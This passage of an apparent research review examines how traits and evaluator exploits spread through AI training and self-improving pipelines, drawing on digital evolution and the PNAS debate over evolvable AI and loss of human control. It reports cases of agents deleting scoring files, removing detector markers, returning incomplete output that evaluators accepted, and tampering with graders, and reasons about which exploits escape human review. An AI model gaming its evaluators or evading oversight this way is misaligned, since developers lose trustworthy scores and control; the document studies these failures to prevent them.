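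Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that scores alone can be enough to pass a preference from one model to another. Their student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge, a copy of the student's original model that favoured one animal, scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Training then made the student more likely to produce the lists that scored better. A parallel run used a judge that favoured a different animal, so any difference between the students came from the judges' preferences.

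Out of 48 combinations of model, animal pair and method, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the 17, the animal that students actually named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, however, those preferences did carry over to the students' answers.

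### Favour and good judgment

For an inherited trait to spread, a judge would also have to favour the models that carry it. A judge may rate a related model's answers higher simply because they are better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how easy it is to confuse a judge's bias toward its own model family with a difference in answer quality. They collected 9,312 judgments from four model families, with no judge scoring its own answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, which is the obvious measure of bias, Qwen's judge looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi's did not look biased at all, but Qwen's answers were also the best in the group and Yi's were the worst.

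It is better to compare different judges on the same answers. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 7.6 percentage points more support than the other judges did, and the gap was the same for Yi. The judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Taking human ratings of the answers into account did not reduce these gaps.

Familiarity seems to explain much of judges' preference for related models. Judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per word, and controlling for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Kim and Choi's judges also scored text by its probability, so the same property might let a judge both favour related models and pass on its own traits, though nobody has tested that link.

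A judge comparing its own answer with another model's may also be unable to tell which is right if it got the question wrong itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

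Some models still favoured their own answers, and only this remaining bias would help a lineage spread. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answers 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' worse answers. On the same questions, the gap was about zero for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models and rose to 11.9 points for the largest.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every model used as a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

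The most relevant evidence for training pipelines comes from *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of smaller models, called students, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students in pairs. In two of the three pairings, the judges clearly favoured students trained on text the judges had written. In the third, between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, they showed almost no such preference.

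The judges identified their own students' answers about as accurately as guessing would. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified the writer of an answer 82% of the time, so the students had inherited recognisable features. In one pairing, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the judges' preference for their own students, and removing the formatting reduced it almost as much.

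### When favour outweighs loss

By the condition derived earlier, a rare trait spreads only if wt is greater than 1, where w is the advantage of its carriers and t is the share of their successors that keep it. As an illustration, suppose a judge's favour gives carriers an advantage of 1.2:

- If 80% of successors keep the trait, wt is 0.96 and the trait declines. Starting at 1% of models, it falls to about 0.65% after ten rounds.
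- If 90% keep it, wt is 1.08 and the trait spreads, reaching about 2.1% after ten rounds and 20% after 48.

An advantage of 1.2 is plausible, although these numbers are not measurements. Li and colleagues report a leakage score, which compares a student's win rate under its related judge with its average win rate under both judges in the pairing. If the two students are equally good and both judges are equally biased, a score of s means a judge picks its related student with probability (1 + s)/2. In a pipeline that keeps the winner of each random pair, a rare favoured student would leave 1 + s times as many successors as the others. The table applies this formula to Li and colleagues' results for students trained on text from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, or from models related to the judges.

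| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage score | Advantage w while rare | t must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% | 1.19–1.22 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Same family and series | 8.9% | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 1.03 | 0.97 |

In the second row, training passed the judge's style to a smaller model and then from that model to another, and the judge still favoured the result almost as strongly. The style was both inherited and favoured, but the judge's verdicts did not decide which student would write the next round's data, so the experiment did not test whether the style would spread.

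The value of t is harder to estimate. In Vo and colleagues' chains, the share of answers showing the owl trait fell from 55.6% to 21.1% over nine generations, but these figures measure how often a model expresses the trait, not what share of its successors inherit it. Every student in the three chains kept some of the trait, so t would be 1 if keeping any of it counts as transmission, even though the trait became weaker. There is also no obvious reason why a judge that reads only numbers would favour a model with the owl trait, unless the judge has a similar bias.

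Many pipelines also mix data from several sources, so each student has several parents. Li and colleagues found that favour rose with the share of the training data that came from the related model, with no clear minimum. In such a pipeline, counting the training examples that carry the trait may make more sense than counting models.

### The loop over several generations

No published experiment seems to have trained a population of models over successive generations, with a model judge choosing the parents, and counted how many models carried a trait in each generation, though some come close. Experiments have shown inheritance and biased selection separately, but together only within a single round of judging.

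Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs. When each new model started from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. In one set of experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth also depended on small details. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but nearly vanished with 26. In these experiments, growth usually made the writing worse, and some of the most superstitiously optimistic models produced little except emojis.

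But traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each model kept its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer the newest model's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original weights mostly prevented this growth. Roe and colleagues imposed the preference to imitate users who like each new model better, so the experiment does not show what a judge would choose. They also trained only one model per round, so a trait could grow stronger but not more common.

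Vo and colleagues mention one earlier experiment, on answer length, that did repeat selection and retraining. In the theoretical study *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) point out that selection by one fixed reward tends to narrow a model's outputs to a few that score highly. They prove that, under certain conditions, selection by several different rewards preserves variety.

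The closest case outside a laboratory is the spread of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit grew over later releases. OpenAI traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher on this reward than other answers to the same problem.

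The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by almost the same proportion without the personality as with it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which training rewards the habit, the model produces it more often, and some of that output becomes training data. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

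Outputs with this trait scored higher, and the trait could pass to later models through generated text. But OpenAI did not report training a model without the reused text, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from inheritance and how much from the reward acting on each new model. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. Such a filter works for a word like "goblin", but it would not have caught a preference for owls passed on through a list of numbers.

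## Whether model pipelines meet the conditions for unintended replicators

Parasites in Tierra and mentions of goblins in ChatGPT spread by very different mechanisms, but both cases met the minimal conditions for natural selection. Automated model pipelines meet these conditions by design. Researchers disagree about the implications, especially about how much people protect themselves by controlling the copying.

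### The cases side by side

For each main case, the table shows what passed from parent to copy, what did the copying, how a variant could affect its own score or retention, and what arose.

| Case | What passed on | What did the copying | How a variant could affect its score or retention | What arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Whole programs | The programs, some with a neighbour's code | No score. Copying faster, capturing processors, claiming extra memory | Parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters, which spread |
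| Soup of random bytes | Stretches of code, up to whole programs | The programs | No score. Overwriting a partner | Self-copying programs, which took over |
| Soup with arithmetic tasks | Whole programs | The programs | Copying well enough to make up for failing the test | Copiers that solved nothing, which spread until better copiers replaced them |
| Avida with Ofria's test | Whole programs | The programs | Reacting to the test's inputs | Fast copiers that looked slow, which spread |
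| EURISKO | Rules | The system, guided by other rules | Editing the record of credit | A rule that claimed other rules' discoveries, with no known offspring |
| GenProg | Program code | The system | Deleting the files used for scoring | Broken programs with perfect scores, spread unknown |
| OpenEvolve, scheduling task | Code, and tricks shown in prompts | The system, with a language model writing changes | Returning incomplete output that the evaluator accepted | Programs that skipped most of the work, which filled the top of three archives |
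| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent code | The parent edits its own code, and the system stores the child | Removing the markers a detector relied on | An agent with a false perfect score and no known offspring |
| Training on model outputs | Habits and preferences, through text or weights | The developers' training software | Producing text that a judge or reward favours | Mentions of goblins, which grew over several releases |

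In Tierra, Avida and the two soups, programs copied themselves, and a program could spread by copying well even if it did nothing useful. In the other five cases, the surrounding system did at least part of the copying. The variants that caused trouble in those five cases did so by raising a score, and none of them was a parasite.

The distinction also affects the remedy. Correcting the evaluator can stop a cheat from spreading, but Tierra has no evaluator to correct.

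The troublesome changes were often small. One flipped bit produced the first Tierra parasite, a few missing characters produced the cache cheat, and agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine had two modifications in its history. In most cases with a score, the variant also got around a check that the designers had thought adequate.

Researchers documented spread in all four systems where programs copied themselves. Among the other five, only the scheduling runs provide clear evidence of spread, since OpenAI could not separate inheritance from the repeated effect of the reward on each new model. This contrast is partly due to how people ran the systems and what they recorded. For example, GenProg stops when a program gets a perfect score, and a parasite that failed to spread in Tierra would have been easy to miss.

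### The argument about evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry set out the case for concern in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry co-wrote the standard book on major transitions in evolution, such as the rise of new forms of heredity. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its deployment can all evolve. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

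1. Evolution needs only information that something copies with changes, where the changes affect how far each version spreads. Prompts, adapters, weights and code can all qualify.
2. In a breeder setting, people choose what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, success depends on competition in an open environment.
3. Ecosystem settings reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple replicators.
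4. AI research is moving towards ecosystem settings, through systems that improve themselves and agents that can deploy themselves.
5. Breeding AI is less safe than breeding animals. Selecting cows for milk doesn't help them escape, but selecting AI for cognitive ability may weaken human control.
6. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, it favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

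The researchers conclude that people must keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They also want developers to check where adapters and merged models come from, and to test routinely for deception so that deceiving becomes a disadvantage, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

The evidence for the third premise is too weak to justify the word "reliably". Parasites evolved in Tierra, where programs could run each other's code, but researchers had to add them to Avida. What evolves in an open environment depends on how the environment allows variants to affect each other.

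An experiment in Avida directly supports the last premise. Ofria's test deleted programs that copied themselves quickly, which favoured fast copiers that looked slow when tested. But his experiment is hard to classify as either a breeder or an ecosystem setting, because the programs copied themselves and competed freely while Ofria imposed a rule about which mutants could stay.

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues consider catastrophe less likely in breeder settings and acknowledge that most self-improving systems still run in sandboxes under human oversight. They also say that AI systems do not yet maintain themselves, because people supply the hardware and power.

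### Domestication

The main counter-argument, made in *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025), predates the PNAS paper. *The Selfish Machine* responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. According to *Evolutionary pressures* in AI Safety Book, such selection could work through people copying models that seem useful more often than models that don't.

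Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. In *The selfish machine*, a version for general readers, Boudry borrows Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that cases of selection range from those that closely resemble evolution in the wild to those that barely qualify. They vary along several dimensions, such as how faithfully copies resemble their parents and how smoothly fitness changes with small alterations.

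Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Human Progress defines a domesticated animal as one whose reproduction people control. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because many roam and choose their own mates. Breeders made dogs tame by not breeding those that attacked people, and AI companies similarly select for obedient and helpful systems. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that advanced AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

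Müller and colleagues object that this picture assumes a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and later users may select for engagement, for evading filters or for attacking computer systems. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his PNAS letter, that selection by many people is still breeding, just as thousands of farmers and dog owners produced crops and breeds without a central plan. He also counts a criminal who selects a model for hacking as a breeder, and attributes the harm to the criminal's purposes.

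He also disputes that the Darwin Gödel Machine is close to an ecosystem, since people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. And he doubts that greater ability leads to loss of control, because decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control.

### The exchange of July 2026

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures. A system that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses, for example, has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests.

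They add that deception, whether evolved or trained, could help AI systems influence people and gain the means to reproduce. They also invoke the precautionary principle, by which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia without understanding their genetics. He concedes this carries some risk. He also thinks the precautionary principle accounts for the dangers of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. He cites opposition to nuclear power as a case where caution caused deaths from air pollution. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

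He mainly argues that current models don't deceive in the biological sense. A moth's false markings helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, but fooling someone has no effect on a deployed language model's future copies. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes the related argument that language models have no drive to maintain themselves. Living things must maintain themselves constantly, and selection gave them drives to do so, whereas language models produce outputs for other people's purposes.

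These are good reasons to doubt that today's models want to reproduce, but an unintended replicator doesn't need drives, and the 45-instruction parasite had none. Boudry's claim about deployed models does not carry over to a pipeline that uses scores to choose which variants have offspring. There, the number of copies a variant leaves can depend directly on whether it fools the evaluator.

The scheduling cheat arose and spread in what Müller and colleagues would call a breeder setting, where people chose the task, wrote the evaluator and controlled every act of copying. Domestication therefore does not rule out unintended replicators, but it does make them depend on the breeder's measurements, so they cannot survive outside the system that scores and copies them. Boudry's argument is stronger on whether current pipelines are producing anything that could survive outside such a system.

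### Measurable thresholds

In a separate letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argue that regulators cannot use it until someone says how to measure it. They propose assessing five properties of a system:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether changes to prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist and pass on
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or merging
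- whether rewards, benchmarks, markets or evasion select among the variants
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has heritable changes, variation and selection. It has the other two properties only in part, because its software creates each new agent with the parent's help and its agents run in a sandbox. OpenEvolve would be similar, although its programs don't edit themselves.

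Rana and Singh also list conditions for release, including bans on autonomous purchases of cloud computing and on unsupervised self-deployment, and a requirement to record how each variant descends from others. Most of these conditions are rules against escape and set no numerical limit. They would help keep a pipeline from becoming an ecosystem, but the scheduling cheat could have spread without breaking either ban.

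Developers could use the earlier condition for spread, wt > 1, as a threshold for investigating traits inside a pipeline. They could estimate the advantage w and the fidelity t from descent records. If wt is above 1, the trait is spreading, and someone should find out whether the designers wanted it.

### A model of AIs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, adapts the standard mathematics of selection to AIs that write their own successors. In biology, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Harris instead places programs on an infinite branching tree, where each program designs its successors and evolution never returns to an earlier program. People control the fitness of each program, meaning how much computing power its descendants get. They do not control what it designs. The amount of program n in the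 next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t),

where yₘ(t) is the current amount of program m, fₘ is its fitness and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n.

A lineage's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants. Suppose the descendants of one program alternate between an average fitness of 1 and 4, while those of another always have 2.2. The first lineage has the higher ordinary average, 2.5, but its geometric mean is 2. After 20 generations, the second lineage is almost seven times as large as the first. A lineage whose exponent stays above that of the rest of the population eventually takes over.

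An exploit that raises an agent's score but ruins its offspring would therefore die out, while one that its descendants keep can last. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores agents by their descendants for a similar reason, though it measures the share of tasks solved rather than growth.

Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, the population gets steadily worse. Harris considers two conditions that prevent this:

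- Under η-preservation, every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of fitness then cannot fall below η times the highest fitness the population can reach. With η = 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of the maximum.
- Under η-locking, every program has at least a probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then approaches the highest reachable value.

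Locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so the guarantee comes from programs that have stopped redesigning themselves. An archive that never discards anything has a similar effect, because it keeps a good variant even if all its offspring are worse. But an archived variant remains a single entry and doesn't multiply as locked copies do.

### When programs can game the measure

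Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. He assumes that the parts add together, that any level of one can occur with any level of the other, and that programs inherit them independently. If locking also holds and fitness is bounded, selection drives both parts to their maximum.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, but he acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests. Automated evaluators scored the programs in GenProg and OpenEvolve, and both systems produced exploits.

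Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions for the known exploits. GenProg's empty-list program could not also sort a list, and the scheduling cheat scored highly because it left out most of the work. When cheating rules out doing the real work, Harris's convergence result still applies to the total score. If a cheat has the highest reachable score, the population ends up cheating and loses the capability.

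A related theorem leads to the same conclusion. If the average usefulness of programs is a continuous and bounded function of their fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches that of the highest-scoring programs, which is desirable only if those programs are useful.

The model leaves out exchange between lineages, although OpenEvolve's prompts and the hyperagents' shared archive both allow it. It also tracks expected proportions, as if the population were infinite. Real pipelines have small populations and differ from digital organisms in several other ways that might make the comparison misleading.

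### Small populations and costly tests

An unintended replicator has fewer chances to arise when there are fewer variants. GenProg bred 40 variants at a time, and a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in total, while the soup with arithmetic tasks held 524,288 programs.

But a small population gives little protection once one has arisen. If a new trait starts in one of N variants and has an advantage s = w − 1, a standard approximation in population genetics gives its chance of taking over as

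(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

A trait with a 2% advantage has about a 3.9% chance of spreading through a population of 4,000 and a 4.9% chance in a population of 40. Even a trait with no advantage has a 2.5% chance in the smaller population. Useless traits can therefore spread by luck, so the spread of a trait in one small run is weak evidence that selection favoured it.

The populations are small partly because evaluating variants takes a lot of resources. This also encourages the use of short tests and lightweight automated judges, which are easier to exploit. Overall, the demands of evaluation probably make unintended replicators rarer in any one run, but not rarer per variant tested.

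By the earlier estimates, copying errors produced Tierra's first parasite roughly once in 10,000 new programs, and a language model produced the scheduling cheat at about the same rate. The match is a coincidence, but a company could easily generate 10,000 programs.

### Few generations

Tierra's full sequence, from the first parasites to the cheaters, took more than a million births at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. None of the pipelines described here has nearly that many births, and their users would have little reason to run them that long.

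This is a strong reason to doubt that current pipelines will evolve complicated parasites or arms races by selection alone. It also supports Boudry's view that a desire for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve unless someone programs it in.

Short runs limit how elaborate an unintended replicator can become, but a simple exploit with a large advantage can still take over a small population in a few rounds.

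Generations can also accumulate across runs. If developers start each search with the winner of the previous one, or train each model on its predecessor's output, a trait can keep spreading after any single run ends.

### Changes written by a language model

Random mutations mostly do damage, whereas a language model can write a working exploit in one step. Müller and colleagues expect such directed changes to make AI evolution much faster than biological evolution. They point out that AI systems can pass on what they have learned, and that they can also combine adapters from different models and borrow public code, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from one another.

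The starting material also differs, because some trained models tend to attack tests and random bytes do not. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The agents had not evolved in that evaluation, but a pipeline that used such models to write its variants could begin with exploits that would have had to evolve in Tierra.

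Repeated invention also changes the condition for spread. Suppose the model writes an exploit into a fraction m of the offspring of honest programs. If wt is below 1, the exploit cannot take over by inheritance, but it doesn't disappear either. While it is rare, its share settles at about

m / (1 − wt).

With m = 0.1% and wt = 0.9, about 1% of programs carry the exploit, ten times as many as without inheritance.

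Directed changes can also hinder a replicator. A model may rewrite so much code that the trait is lost, which lowers t, and a model trained to be honest may seldom write exploits. The choice of model also seemed to matter for the scheduling cheat. Overall, using a language model makes replicators that depend on accidental damage less likely. Whether it makes exploits of the evaluator more or less likely depends on the model.

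### Human review

Boudry notes that AI companies retrain models when they find deceptive behaviour, so such behaviour currently reduces a model's chance of having successors, unlike in Tierra, where nobody removed the parasites. The effect of this retraining depends on when people look for the behaviour. In the cache study, the longer run had already discarded its best legitimate program by the time people found the cheat.

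Reviewing variants during a run can stop a trait from spreading. If reviewers remove a share c of its carriers before those carriers reproduce, the trait's advantage falls from w to w(1 − c). An exploit with w = 3 becomes less common if reviewers remove more than two thirds of its carriers.

But some exploits are harder for reviewers to see than others. Suppose two exploits both have w = 3 and always pass to their carriers' copies, and reviewers catch 90% of the carriers of the more obvious one and 50% of the carriers of the other. The more obvious exploit then has an effective advantage of 0.3 and dies out, while the one that is harder to see has 1.5 and spreads. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* applies the same reasoning to every imperfect attempt to control reproduction.

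Lo and Zhao reach a similar result in a model where people penalise AI systems they judge to be self-serving. Weak penalties don't discourage self-serving behaviour. If evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can make appearing compliant or evading control more advantageous than complying. Genuine compliance has the advantage only when penalties are of intermediate strength.

Human review therefore makes unintended replicators less likely overall, if reviewers check variants before they reproduce and catch most of the replicators. Those that remain will tend to be ones reviewers cannot easily recognise. Automated pipelines have the least of this protection because they are designed to run many rounds without a person reading each variant.

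## Experimental controls from digital evolution

A run of Tierra or Avida can produce millions of programs, too many for anyone to read. Researchers therefore use controls to contain evolving code, keep some replicators from arising, detect others and help explain why a replicator spread. Many of these controls would also work in automated model pipelines, though each would miss something.

### Containing replicators

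Ray gave three reasons for running his organisms only on a simulated computer. The most urgent was safety, because evolving machine code might turn into viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. Organisms written for a real processor would also become obsolete when the processor did. Finally, almost any mutation breaks real machine code, so it might not evolve much. Ray noted that this last point could make the other two irrelevant.

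A Tierra program is only data to the real computer, and Ray considered it no more of a threat than a text file. The protection comes largely from Tierra's language, because no real processor is built to run its 32 instructions. A program that leaked out would therefore have nothing to run on.

The equivalent in a pipeline is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and machines a variant can reach. It gives weaker protection, because most pipeline variants are ordinary code, such as Python, that runs on almost any computer. A sandbox therefore has to block every way out. Ray's point about mutation doesn't apply here either, because a language model can change ordinary code without breaking it.

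Containment does not stop replicators from spreading within a system, as Tierra's parasites and the scheduling cheat both did. People also take results out of the sandbox on purpose. If they train a new model on text from a contained one, a hidden trait can pass to the new model through that text.

### Preventing replicators

Several exploits worked because variants could change something the evaluator used, such as target files, credit records or log markers. Developers can prevent this by running the evaluator on a separate machine, sending it only the variant's output as plain data, and having it gather its own evidence. These measures don't correct a bad test, so GenProg's empty list would still pass.

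Separate memories like Avida's prevent parasites from running a neighbour's code. The equivalent in a pipeline would be to give each variant its own files and tools and no access to other variants' notes. The separation is incomplete if the language model's prompt includes other stored programs. Removing those programs from the prompt also stops useful code from passing between lineages. Without such exchange, programs in the soup with arithmetic tasks solved only the linear ones.

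Some researchers also ban exact copies. In Lee Spector's Pushpop, programs try to solve a problem and also build their own offspring, an approach called autoconstructive evolution. *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) explains why such systems cannot allow clones. A clone keeps its parent's score, whereas a program that varies its offspring risks making them worse. If a program that copies itself exactly also scores reasonably well, its identical descendants soon fill the population, and evolution stops because they can't produce anything new.

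The software discards clones or replaces them with random programs. The researchers could have added random mutations to the clones instead, but this would have weakened selection for programs that evolve their own ways to vary offspring, which the approach was meant to produce.

AutoDoG, the 2016 system, has a stricter test:

1. The software runs a new program several times, using the program as its own mate, to produce temporary children.
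2. The program passes if the children differ from it and from each other, and if some differ from it by larger amounts than others.
3. If it fails, the software tries a random program instead. If that fails too, an empty program takes its place.

The test removes clones, and the random replacements it brings in can also contribute to a solution. In one run, a replacement that entered in generation 91 founded the lineage that eventually solved the problem. Spector and colleagues say they don't know which of AutoDoG's features account for its success.

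The closest equivalent to AutoDoG's test in current pipelines is a duplicate filter. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes one that rejects programs too similar to stored ones and can also use a language model to judge whether a program is new. An exploit could still pass this filter if it were written in sufficiently different code. AutoDoG's test instead considers a program's future offspring. A pipeline could similarly have an agent modify itself several times and compare the results. This might catch agents that stay in the archive by making only trivial changes, but only if the comparison covers the children's behavior, since an agent could make its children's code differ by rewriting comments.

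### Detecting replicators

Ray's software included a "genebanker" that saved each new genotype (an exact sequence of instructions) to a file once it had reproduced twice and at least one offspring was identical to it. The file also recorded the genotype's immediate ancestor, how many instructions the genotype ran in its first two reproductions, and how many errors it generated in them. From these files, Ray could reconstruct the family tree of all the saved genotypes.

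His threshold excluded variants that never produced an exact copy. In a pipeline where a language model rewrites each offspring, the same rule would exclude almost every variant, so the software should save them all. This is practical when a run produces hundreds or thousands of programs.

*The effect of natural selection on the performance of maximum parsimony* notes that Avida can record a population's ancestry perfectly. Ortega and colleagues describe a separate database of more than a million Avida organisms, which includes each organism's full code and the instructions it ran. A pipeline needs to record each program's ancestry and code, and also the instructions it ran, because the code alone may not show what the program did during a test.

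Some pipelines already store much of this. *EvoMaestro* (2026) records each program as a node in a family tree, with its code, scores, edits and the language model's reasoning. But tricks can also spread through example programs and shared notes, so the record should include all of the model's input. It should also include lineages that died out. Researchers often delete these to save space, but in a pipeline they may contain failed exploits, which help researchers estimate how often exploits arise.

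Replication tests, such as the detector for the BFF soup, give more direct evidence. Testing a variant alone and with others can also reveal a parasite. To test a self-modifying agent this way, researchers could start one archive with only that agent and another with that agent and others, then check in which archives it produces working children.

This test is uninformative in systems with built-in copying, because no variant copies itself. The scheduling cheat would fail it despite having spread through a third of a run. A better test for these systems is to add one program with the trait to an archive of programs without it, then count that program's descendants.

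### Telling an advantage from luck

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics to separate adaptation from chance. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to every component of interest, such as a gene or a whole genotype. In the simplest version, component i's activity at time t is

aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t),

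where Δᵢ is 1 at each step when the component exists and 0 otherwise. Dividing the total activity by the number of components gives the mean activity. A second statistic, new activity, covers only components whose counters have recently reached a level that chance alone seldom produces.

Mean activity may keep growing while new activity falls to zero. Bedau (1999), in *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution*, gives the example of a population in which old adaptations persist but no new ones succeed.

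A useless component's counter also rises as long as the component survives. The researchers therefore compare each run with a "neutral shadow", which works as follows:

1. Whenever an individual is born in the real run, the software picks a parent at random in the shadow population and copies its genotype, with the same mutation rate as in the real run.
2. Whenever an individual dies in the real run, the software removes a random individual from the shadow.
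3. The researchers subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's. What remains is evidence of adaptation.

Bedau and colleagues tested this on Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. Mean activity was about the same as in the shadow when agents had a low chance of interacting (0.05) and the tax on their resources was low (0.01), but much higher than in the shadow when these values were 0.85 and 0.15. With almost no mutation, usually only one genotype existed at a time, and its counter rose steadily in both populations, so its long survival was not evidence of an advantage.

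A shadow of this kind would take little compute to run for a pipeline, because its members are only labels and need no language model or evaluator. A developer could run thousands of shadows from the log of one real run.

In a simple case, the result can even be calculated. Suppose an archive never discards anything, the software picks every parent at random, and offspring always inherit the trait. If the trait first appears in one program when the archive holds m programs, the chance that its share ends up above x in a long run is

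(1 − x)ᵐ⁻¹.

The chance of exceeding one third is about 20% for m = 5, 2.6% for m = 10 and 0.05% for m = 20. A trait that appears early can therefore fill much of an archive by luck.

Age would be a poor measure in such an archive because every variant's counter rises at the same rate. Counting the programs that carry a trait would work better, and Bedau's method allows counters based on how common a component is or how much it is used.

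Researchers have to decide in advance what to count. If they count whole programs, they may miss a trick that passes between otherwise different programs. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

A shadow can also drift too far from the real run. Channon's *Passing the ALife test* applied the statistics to Geb, a simulated world of organisms controlled by neural networks, which became the first artificial system to pass the test for unbounded evolution. Channon then looked for flaws in the test. He argues that successful components in the real population tend to cluster together, so their mutants are more likely to succeed than mutants in the shadow. He proposes regularly resetting the shadow to match the real population and comparing only the growth between resets.

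Even a perfect neutral shadow, a parallel run with random selection, can't be used to tell a cheat from a real improvement, because both spread faster than they would by chance. A person or a cheat-detecting agent still has to check what the trait does.

### Explaining why a replicator spread

In a replay experiment, researchers restart a run many times from a saved state, with different random numbers each time, and measure how often an outcome recurs. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) demonstrate this in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, with programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. They evolved 1,000 populations, and only three found a perfect solution within 200 generations. They then replayed these three populations 100 times from every generation up to the solution.

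In one population, the share of successful replays jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, although the solution did not appear until generation 75. Neither the best score nor the dominant lineage changed at generation 39, so a record of scores and direct ancestors would not have shown whatever made the solution more likely.

Developers could replay a cheating run in the same way. The scheduling cheat was rare, so if half the replays from one archive produced it, something in that archive must have made it much more likely. To save money, developers could first replay from a few widely spaced points, then from more points within the interval where the share of replays that cheat rises most.

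They could also change the saved state before restarting. Ferguson and Lalejini call this an engineered replay. For example, if an offspring has two new mutations, researchers can start separate replays with neither, both or only one of them. For the scheduling cheat, a useful comparison would start just after the first cheating program appeared:

- In one set of replays, nothing changes.
- In another, the program can be a parent but never appears as an example in prompts for other programs.
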